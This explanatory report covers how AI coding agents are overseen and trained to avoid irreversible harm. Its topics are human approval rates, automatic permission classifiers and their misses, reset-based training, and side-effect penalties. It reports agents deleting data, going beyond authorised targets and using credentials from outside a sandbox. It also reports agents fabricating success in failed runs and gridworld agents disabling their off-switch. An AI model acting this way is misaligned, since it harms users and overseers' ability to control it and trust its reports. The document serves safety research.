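People check badly when they have to check too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless checking, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve those too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission requests turned off.

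In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Fatigue explains only part of why people missed dangerous commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so even at the start they missed about five in six. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer guarding her company's database might look harder. Anthropic, which sells the product, also had an interest in the result. Still, these factors would need to have a very large effect to close the gap.

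In the dataset example, suppose the deleted data cannot be recovered and the $1 check catches only 13.6% of the deletions that someone would regret. Checking is then worth about −$34, which is hardly better than deleting at once and much worse than never deleting anything. If the check catches 89% of those deletions, it is worth about $3. It has to catch about 83% of them to be better than never deleting anything.

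Requiring both kinds of approval would have helped little in Anthropic's experiment. The testers caught only six commands that the automatic reviewer missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%.

### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which actions that can't change anything go ahead without review. Edits inside the project folder also skip review because the developer can inspect them through version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier is instructed to block actions that cause irreversible loss, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data to outsiders.

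The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. It sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

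In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

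At that miss rate, a $1 check on the dataset would be worth about nine cents, barely more than never deleting. An automatic check presumably costs much less than $1, but most of the remaining loss comes from the mistakes it misses. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, which is sensible if they are willing to check them carefully, but the testers mostly weren't.

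Results from real use agree with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's data, has built a similar reviewer that, unlike Anthropic's classifier, can open files to find out what a command would do. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Before Cursor introduced it, some business customers had seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak give no figure for the dangerous actions it misses, so the fall in blocked actions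 doesn't show that the reviewer is safe.

Some checks don't need an AI model. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that checks, before a typed command runs, that the command exists, is correctly written and accepts the options the agent has given it. The program caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones, usually within three milliseconds.

Althoubi also studied how agents specify edits to code. If an agent identified the lines to replace by number and the file had shifted by one line, the edit silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time. If the agent quoted the exact text to be replaced, the edit either worked or failed with an error. A developer can prevent that kind of damage by choosing a safer format, without requiring anyone to approve the edits. But a safer format doesn't prevent unwise actions that are correctly written, such as a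 command to delete the wrong database.

### What official guidance requires

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced rules for agents in government on June 4, 2026, as an addition to its technical standard for AI. The agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires government agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions and to maintain human oversight. The oversight measures it lists include reviews at key stages, real-time monitoring and "enabling human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions".

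The rules allow two kinds of oversight. With a human in the loop, the agent typically waits for a person's decision at certain points. The Digital Transformation Agency explains that with a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while people watch and intervene when necessary. Watching may be enough for actions that someone can reverse, but it would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. The listed measure doesn't say that a person must approve an irreversible action before it happens, so an agency could build a way to intervene that is too slow to prevent one.

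*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that the timing of checks matters more than their number. It recommends that people concentrate on the moments before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and warns that constant approval leads to "habituation, fatigue, and superficial consent". It adds that a request that arrives after the agent has made a payment comes too late.

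An organisation that buys an agent may have trouble finding out when it will stop for a check. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed how the system recorded or monitored the agent's actions, but only six clearly showed where it would stop for a check, and two how anyone would recover from a mistake. The companies may have safeguards that they don't describe. But Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so a typical product's documentation may reveal even less.

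## Whether agents trained with resets learn to expect undo

AgentAbstain's paired tasks showed that agents often continue when they should stop, and their training may be part of the cause. Pan's essay suggests that agents, like developers, assume their actions can be undone. They could have learned this by training in environments that are reset after every attempt.

### Episodes and resets

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a program scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Each attempt is called an episode. After each episode, a person or program resets the environment, returning it to its starting state.

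In symbols, training looks for the policy with the highest average value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … + γⁿ*r*ₙ

where *r* is the reward at each step, *n* is the last step of the episode, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Nothing that happens after step *n* is in the sum. Damage that comes to light later, or that the reward doesn't measure, costs the agent nothing.

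Resets are useful because they make an agent practise the whole task. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated agent without resets to swing a ball into a cup. Once the ball was in, the agent got the most reward by keeping it there, so it never learned to catch the ball from below.

Developers also train some coding agents with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes training GPT-5-Codex this way on real coding tasks, partly so that it would keep running tests until they passed. If each task starts in a fresh environment, an agent that deletes something the tests don't use scores as well as one that leaves it alone.

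### When a reset teaches carelessness

Suppose an agent has to free disk space before a test can run. It can delete a folder of product photos, which takes one step, or copy the folder to another drive and then delete it, which takes four. It earns 1 point if the test passes and loses 0.01 for each step.

| What depends on the photos | Score for deleting | Score for copying first | Route the agent learns |
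|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the episode | 0.99 | 0.96 | Delete |
| A customer's request a week later | 0.99 | 0.96 | Delete |
| A later step of the same episode, one time in ten, and the test fails without them | 0.89 | 0.96 | Copy first |
| The score itself, which drops by 0.5 if the photos are lost | 0.49 | 0.96 | Copy first |

In every row, a reset follows the episode, but the agent learns to be careless only where the loss doesn't lower its score before the episode ends. Even an occasional penalty can prevent this. If losing the photos lowers the score by 0.5, checking for them in just over 6% of episodes is enough for copying to score higher on average.

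OpenAI used an incentive of this kind after noticing that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made while they were working. In training GPT-5.3-Codex, it had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. Such rewards cover only the damage that someone thought to include, so an agent that has learned not to delete photos may still delete invoices.

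An agent can learn from resets to ignore a loss without learning that anyone will repair it, so "expecting undo" is also a slightly misleading description of what a reset teaches. A developer who restores a table sees it come back, but the agent's episode ends before the reset, so it never sees the photos return. An agent is more likely to learn to expect undo by using it during an episode, as when it changes a file, runs the tests and changes the file back, which coding tasks give it many chances to do.

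The two habits need different remedies. Telling an agent that an action is final should make it more careful if it expects undo, but an agent that has learned to ignore the damage may go ahead anyway.

### Teaching an agent to return to the start

Robotics researchers had a practical reason to avoid resets, which required a person to pick up whatever the robot dropped. Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to undo it. They rewarded the second for returning the environment to its starting state.

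The second policy could also interrupt the first. Before each action, the system estimated how well the reset policy would do afterwards. In the simplest version, this estimate, *Q*, is the probability of returning to the start. If *Q* fell below a chosen minimum, the system cancelled the action and the reset policy took over. If several attempts to return failed, the system requested a manual reset.

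In a small grid world, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. Another grid had two goals with equal rewards, but the agent could never leave one of them once it arrived. The equal rewards gave the task policy no incentive to avoid that goal, but the reset policy kept the agent away from it.

The researchers then tried simulated robots. An arm learning to push a puck eventually did as well as one trained in the usual way, with half as many manual resets. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a better score. But the method treated breaking a wine glass as no worse than pushing a block out of reach, because both required a manual reset.

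The agent also couldn't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it had been in that state or a similar one. That is an argument for resets, since they let an agent make an otherwise permanent mistake many times in training and lose only points.

If applied strictly, the rule would stop an office agent from ever sending an email, because the reset policy can detect that an action is final but not whether somebody wanted it.

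### Judging reversibility from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, used a simpler signal, the order in which observations occur. For example, a whole glass can come before a broken one but never after it. They trained a classifier to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. If the classifier was very confident, the system treated the change between them as irreversible. Because both observations come from the same run, a reset between runs can't make a broken glass look repairable.

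They also proved that, if the estimate is accurate, the estimated probability that the earlier state comes after the later one is at least half the agent's chance of returning to the earlier state. If the estimate is 2%, for instance, the chance of returning is at most 4%. But this is the chance under the agent's current behaviour, so leaving a state that the agent could easily return to but never does will also look irreversible. The method therefore needs an agent that varies what it does.

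Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the idea in a game called Turf, where an agent earns a reward for reaching a goal. It can cross grass, which its steps ruin, or take a stone path. An ordinary agent showed no preference between the two routes, but it learned to take the path when it was penalized for changes that the classifier rated as hard to reverse.

A stricter version rejected such actions and made the agent choose again. After the classifier had learned from recordings of random walks, the agent never stepped on the grass, even during training, though it learned more slowly. The same method let a policy that moved at random balance a pole on a cart almost indefinitely, in a test limited to 50,000 steps. Two standard learning methods lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

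The penalty lets an agent take an irreversible action when the reward is large enough, whereas the veto never does. The penalty is more useful for an agent that sends emails its user wants sent, but it also allows any amount of damage if the reward is large enough.

### Handing over near danger

In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), people define what the robot must not do, such as knock over a block. A "safety critic" estimates the chance that the next action will lead to a violation. If that chance is above a limit, a second policy takes over and steers the robot somewhere safer, which doesn't have to be where it started.

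The researchers trained the critic on recordings that included violations before training began on the task itself. For one task they used 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good results. Their experiments included six simulated tasks and a real surgical robot. The robot had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles.

The researchers measured the ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the robot, where they ran each method only three times. Every violation still ended the episode, so the robot never had to keep working among the blocks it had knocked over.

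### How the three methods fared later

*POLAR* treats all three methods as forerunners of its own reversibility scores. Robotics researchers also built on them. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) used a classifier to judge whether a robot was already in an irreversible state and should ask a person for help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticized Grinsztajn's method for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and applying one threshold everywhere. It added an explicit rollback step.

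The hardest test is *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a set of simulated tasks with adjustable irreversibility. In one task, a robot arm moves a cube toward a target on a table, and increasing the irreversibility places the target closer to the edge. As the target got closer, the share of tests that ended with the cube out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for an agent trained without resets. When the researchers added a shelf within the arm's reach, the cube left the table just as often, but the arm could always get it back.

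Leave No Trace and Recovery RL were among the methods tested on a navigation task where a strong inward pull could trap the agent permanently. Agents using either method were trapped more often as the trap grew. This did not happen in a matching version where the pull was weak enough to escape. Without resets, even a small risk at each step adds up over a long run.

These results complicate the claim that resets make agents careless, because the agents trained with resets were the ones that kept the cube on the table. An agent that loses the cube can't finish the task, so its score already discouraged the mistake. In a walking task, though, resets also prevented the robot's joints from failing, which may have made those agents look more careful than they were.

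A new safety system by Shaik and Venkataraman accurately predicted when the cube would fall, but the arm couldn't reach around to stop it. They also gave camera images to Qwen2-VL, a model that handles pictures and text, and asked whether the robot could still recover. Its answers scored 0.52, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. A simple classifier that read the model's internal signals scored above 0.95, so those signals contained information that the model's answers didn't reflect.

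### Giving a language-model agent its own undo button

Language-model agents learn from human writing as well as from scored episodes. That writing includes warnings about backups and decades of examples of developers trying things and reverting them, so an agent could have learned to expect undo from those examples even if its training environments had never been reset.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ROLLBACK THE WORLD, KEEP THE REFLECTION*, gave such agents a rollback tool. An agent that is stuck calls the tool and explains why. A reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions, decides whether to go back. The reviewer also checks every few steps for problems the agent has missed. If it approves a rollback, the system restores the latest saved state that avoids the problem but keeps notes on what the agent learned.

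The researchers tested agents that had a means of recovery, using three models, on simulated household chores, science experiments and general research questions. The agents' average success rate was 5 to 8 percentage points higher than that of agents without one.

| What DeepSeek-V3 kept or restored | Science tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No recovery method | 67.9% |
| Restored the earlier state only | 69.4% |
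| Kept the notes only | 70.5% |
| Restored the state and kept the notes | 76.8% |

An older rollback method lowered DeepSeek-V3's average score across the three sets of tasks from 62.9% to 47.7%, so being able to roll back does not guarantee better results.

Every environment in these tests could be restored, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent with a rollback tool takes more risks, or what it does when the tool can't help. The tool also didn't change the models, so it can't have given them a lasting habit. Training a model on thousands of such runs might create one, because its mistakes would be undone during the episode and it would earn points afterwards.

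### What coding agents do after a serious mistake

If agents relied on undo, they might act on guesses and check them later. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each run, it identifies the mistake that decided the outcome and the point after which the agent never recovered.

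Half of the agents had made the decisive mistake by step 7, in runs that typically lasted 27 steps. The first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without an error message, so the agent built an entire website in the wrong place and discovered the mistake at step 23.

The most common cause of failure, in 31% of failed runs, was acting on an unverified assumption. This could reflect a habit of acting before checking, but it could also reflect a failure to identify the assumption. In another 24%, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge, which is unrelated to undo.

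Only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon after the point of no recovery. In the rest, agents mostly repaired the wrong problem, repeated themselves or ran checks that could no longer help. Agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, usually after the run was beyond recovery.

"Beyond recovery" here means only that the agent didn't recover. One command could have moved the misplaced website to the right folder. The runs took place in isolated containers, and the tests scored only the final result, so the study provides little evidence about permanent damage. Most of the models date from 2025.

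Agents made at least one mistake in 71% of successful runs, so mistakes alone didn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. They responded to at least one warning sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

### Developers' tests of destructive behaviour

AI companies publish system cards describing how they tested a new model, and several of these report on destructive or unauthorised actions. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) quotes OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was more destructive than GPT-5.5 in simulated internal use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the tests of destructive actions in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI later tested whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target.

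*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports how often Claude models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

| What the test counted | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive behaviour in simulated internal use | GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.019% | GPT-5.5, 0.003% |
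| Destructive actions in a dedicated test | Claude Opus 4.5, 25.0% | Claude Mythos Preview, 0.8% |
| Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards, 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |
| Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Claude Mythos 5, 39% | Claude Opus 5.5, 3.3%, and Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.1% |

The rows aren't comparable, because some tests were designed to tempt the model and others resemble ordinary work. The last two rows also count boundary crossings, whether or not they cause permanent harm. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in other recent Claude models' output, so its 3.1% may be lower than its rate in real use.

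Careless behaviour is therefore well documented, and newer models have not always been better, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI reports that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. AI companies presumably reset the practice environments of all these models. If so, resets can't explain the large differences between them, though they could still raise the rate of careless behaviour in every model.

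The companies' explanations don't mention resets. In its card, OpenAI attributes Sol's behaviour to "overeagerness" and to assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal signals indicate it is aware that these actions are "transgressive". This is evidence that the model isn't simply ignorant of the rules, but a model can know that an action is forbidden and still assume that somebody could reverse it.

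Warnings nearly eliminated harm by one model that Wang and colleagues tested, which suggests that some agents behave better once they know the consequences. In the UK AI Security Institute's replay, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person made no difference. The first model may have wrongly assumed its actions were harmless, while Mythos 5 may not have given the harm enough weight. Neither result shows what in training was responsible.

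### An experiment that would isolate the cause

Nobody has published a comparison of language-model agents that differ only in whether their training environments were reset. Researchers could make one by training four copies of the same model on the same coding tasks. For two copies, they would restore the environment after every task. For the other two, damage would carry over, so an agent might delete a folder and need it three tasks later. Training would have to count that later failure against the deletion, or the agent would learn nothing from it. One copy in each pair would also receive a direct penalty for damage.

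The researchers would then test all four on unfamiliar tasks that could be completed quickly through a destructive action, such as deleting cloud storage or cancelling simulated customers' orders, or more slowly through a safe one. As in Shaik and Venkataraman's matched tasks, each task would have two versions, differing only in whether the agent could restore what it had destroyed. The researchers would state plainly in the instructions which version the agent had been given.

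| How the copy was trained | Destructive choices if resets themselves cause carelessness | Destructive choices if unscored damage is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reset, no penalty | Many | Many |
| Reset, with a penalty | Many | Few |
| Damage carries over, no direct penalty | Few | Few |
| Damage carries over, with a penalty | Few | Few |

The two explanations lead to different predictions about the copy trained with both resets and a penalty. If it was careful only about the kinds of damage it had been penalised for, the penalty would have taught it a list of things to avoid, whereas living with the consequences might have taught the other copies to be more cautious in general.

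A fifth copy, trained with a rollback tool and tested without one, would show more directly whether an agent can learn to expect undo. If this copy took the destructive route more often than the others, even after being told that nothing could be restored, it would have learned the habit Pan describes.

Training results vary by chance, so the researchers would need to train each kind of copy several times. They would also need many tests. If a copy made destructive choices 3% of the time, 1,000 tests would produce about 30 of them, enough to detect a doubling but not a difference as small as the one between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

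## The case for penalising irreversible change in the agent's objective

Penalties for particular kinds of damage leave gaps, because nobody can list everything an agent might break. Some researchers therefore propose adding to the agent's objective a general penalty for any action that leaves fewer things possible afterwards.

A side effect is a change to the world that the task didn't call for, and coding agents cause many of them. *SABER* (2026) tests these agents in project folders they can alter. In one scenario, with a harmless user request and no attacker, the agents did harm in 68.3% of runs. The harm came from how they did the task, so teaching them to refuse bad requests would not have prevented it.

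### Reward minus a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. After each action, the agent receives

*r*(*s*, *a*) − β × *d*(*s*′; *b*)

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, where a state describes everything the designer has chosen to represent. The action leads to a new state, *s*′. The deviation *d* measures how far *s*′ is from a baseline state *b*, such as the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The weight β sets how much that deviation counts against the task reward.

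As with the penalty Grinsztajn and colleagues used, the agent can still act irreversibly when the reward is large enough. It could break eggs to make an omelette, but would not walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

### Why losing the way back is too crude a measure

The simplest deviation is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the highest average value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

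where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y* and γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent needs two steps, *R* is 0.81. If the agent can never get there, *R* is 0. The deviation is then 1 − *R*(*s*′; *b*).

Any irreversible action reduces *R* to 0 and raises the deviation to its maximum of 1, so the penalty is 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Once the agent has done something irreversible that its task requires, such as breaking an egg for an omelette, further irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire, adds nothing to the penalty. Leave No Trace, Eysenbach's method for returning an agent to its starting state, had the same weakness.

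Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares. A box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Even the push to the right is strictly irreversible, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Both pushes get the same penalty of 1, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to take the longer route.

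### Counting the states an action puts out of reach

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose instead, looks at every state rather than just one:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*s*′; *s*), 0)

The sum runs over all states *s*, and |*S*| is the number of states. For each state, the formula measures how much less reachable it is from the current state than from the baseline, and ignores any gains.

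In a version of the box game with four states and γ = 1, each state is either reachable or not. If the agent does nothing, it can reach all four. Pushing the box into the corner cuts that to two, so the deviation is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If the short route earns 3 points and a safe route that keeps all four states reachable earns 2, the short route is worth 3 − 0.5β after the penalty, and the agent switches to the safe route once β exceeds 2.

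In the actual gridworld, the safe push also makes some states unreachable. Suppose that it leaves three of the four states reachable, a deviation of 0.25, and that doing nothing earns 0.

| Weight β | Short route | Safe route | Doing nothing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0 | Pushes the box into the corner |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Takes the safe route |
| 9 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0 | Nothing |

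The agent prefers the safe route only when β is between 4 and 8. The cruder measure subtracts the full β from each route's score, so no value of β makes the agent prefer the safe one.

A designer usually has to find the right weight by trial. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the usual method, starting high and reducing the weight until the agent does something useful, can skip the range of weights that work. In this example, a designer who starts at 9 and divides by three goes from an agent that does nothing to one that traps the box.

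### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost possibilities by goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on that goal if it took action *a* now and then did its best. The penalty is

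Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, no action)|

divided by the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, no action), so that the units of the goals don't matter, and multiplied by a weight.

Suppose one auxiliary goal is to print a photo catalogue and another is to store new invoices. If the agent does nothing, it can earn 10 on the first and 8 on the second. If it deletes the photos, the first falls to 4, and the second rises to 9 because deletion frees disk space. The penalty before weighting is the sum of the absolute changes divided by the total for doing nothing, which is (6 + 1)/18, or about 0.39.

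The goals can be unrelated to what the designer cares about. In the box game, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to keep the box out of the corner. They think this works because many goals depend on the same things. A broken vase hinders every goal that involves the vase, and probably any goal the designer forgot to mention.

Penalising the agent for gaining abilities, as well as for losing them, can discourage it from disabling its off-switch. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counts only losses assigns this no penalty. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also keep an agent from making improvements that people want.

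### Rewarding the agent for tasks nobody has set yet

Agents trained with resets can ignore damage that comes to light after an episode ends. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that earns extra reward according to how well it could do on an imaginary second task, starting from the state the first task left behind, with no reset in between. The second task is to reach a randomly chosen state, and the reward is γᴺ if the agent would need *N* steps. An agent that has smashed a vase earns nothing for any future task that needs the vase intact.

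On its own, this reward gives the agent an incentive to interfere with people. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent gains by taking the food away, because eating it would make every future task involving that food impossible.

The researchers therefore run an imaginary second agent that did nothing during the first task. If that agent would need *N*′ steps, the future task is worth γ raised to the larger of *N* and *N*′. Suppose γ is 0.9 and doing nothing would leave a goal two steps away, for a value of 0.81. If the agent's actions leave the goal five steps away, the value falls to 0.59. If they leave it one step away, the value stays at 0.81. The agent gains nothing by saving food that the person would have eaten anyway. The researchers proved that, in environments where nothing happens by chance, this reward never gives the agent a reason to interfere. In those environments,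 it also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Three baselines and their faults

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both need a baseline, and each of the three baselines researchers have tried gives the agent a bad incentive.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the result with | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | The agent prevents changes made by other people |
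| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed effects |

To test for the first fault, Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt, where a customer eats the dish that reaches the end. Eating the dish is an irreversible departure from the starting state, so an agent penalised for such departures has a reason to take the dish off the belt. An agent managing a shop's database would similarly have a reason to block new orders.

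The inaction baseline avoids this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Similarly, an agent that issues refunds might pay a customer and then try to reclaim the money.

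Stepwise inaction penalises the agent once for each change, when it acts, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the change. This method can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break whatever the agent did next, so the penalty never counts the breakage. Researchers partly fix this by comparing simulations of the future after the action and after no action.

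That remedy fails in another example. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation shows the broken vase, so the agent is penalised when it opens the door. From then on, the breakage is part of the baseline, so closing the door behind it does not reduce the agent's penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the inaction baseline is better because it rewards closing the door. Lindner and colleagues replied that closing the door reverses only a step towards completing the task, while putting the vase back on the belt reverses the result the task was meant to achieve. They argued that no existing baseline lets the agent close the door but stops it from putting the vase back. A designer could keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays safe, but many tasks have no clear finished state to reward,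 and an agent that still receives reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a compromise in which the agent plans over a short window and undoes its changes only within that window. Naiff and Goel think undoing older changes is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions based on them.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline for measuring an agent's side effects. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, letting go of the wheel at almost any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats does less damage than a crash, so the agent would not be penalised for it.

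### Results in gridworlds

In the 2018 study, Krakovna and colleagues combined three deviation measures with the three baselines and ran each combination 20 times. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the bad behaviour as 0. In the box game, the measure based only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility preservation scored close to 1. In the sushi restaurant, those two measures scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and nearly 1 with the other two baselines.

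Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, including the box game, the vase on the belt and one where the agent has an off-switch. Attainable utility preservation with stepwise inaction and simulated futures passed all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed on the vase and the off-switch, and an ordinary agent passed only two tests. When the researchers changed their own method to penalise only losses, the agent also disabled its off-switch. They expect relative reachability would pass every test if it used their baseline and penalised gains too, so whether the penalty measures reachable states or attainable goals may matter less than the baseline and whether gains count.

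The 2020 study by Krakovna and colleagues added two puzzles in which the agent collects coins from among boxes. Collected coins disappear, so the agent can't finish the task without making an irreversible change. The table gives the average number of bad events per episode. Its results for the future-task method come from an approximate version that used a neural network to estimate which goals the agent could reach.

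| Extra reward | Sushi taken from the customer | Vase broken | Box trapped | Side effects with two boxes and coins | Side effects with three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

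The reward for being able to return worked only in the vase game, where the agent could finish without doing anything irreversible. In the coin puzzles, the agent lost that reward when it picked up its first coin, and then pushed boxes against walls as an agent with no penalty would. An exact version of the future-tasks method with a baseline made no mistakes in the first four games, but it ran out of memory on the largest, which had only three boxes and three coins.

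### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) designed *SafeLife 1.0* to be a harder test than a few hand-made puzzles. The game follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building some patterns or removing others. Fragile green patterns lie in between, and the agent earns nothing for leaving them alone.

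To score side effects, the program continues the game for 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, does the same for a copy of the game in which the agent never acted, and compares the final positions of the green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley say that nobody should train an agent on this score, because the agent would learn to protect green cells in particular instead of avoiding damage in general.

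Agents given a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state tended to do nothing when the penalty's weight was large. In levels with spawners, which keep producing new cells at random, penalised agents would destroy the spawners rather than let the board change.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a program derived from images the agent gathered by moving at random. They compared this agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

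| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The agent could sometimes do less damage without doing worse at its job, which is encouraging because designers often expect safety to reduce performance. But the damage was still far from zero, and the researchers scored the agents on the same levels the agents had trained on. Adding more auxiliary goals made the results worse, the opposite of what the gridworld results had suggested, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When the penalty had a high weight, the agent stopped moving.

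*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's training signal to train a separate safety agent intended to transfer between tasks. If it does transfer, designers would not have to teach each new agent caution from scratch.

### Estimating what an agent can still reach

An agent that handles a shop's files and email has to deal with far more possible states than there are in any of these games. Relative reachability compares every pair of states. A database with ten yes-or-no entries has 1,024 states and about a million pairs, and one with 20 entries has about a trillion pairs. The full calculation is impossible for a real business, so the agent has to estimate.

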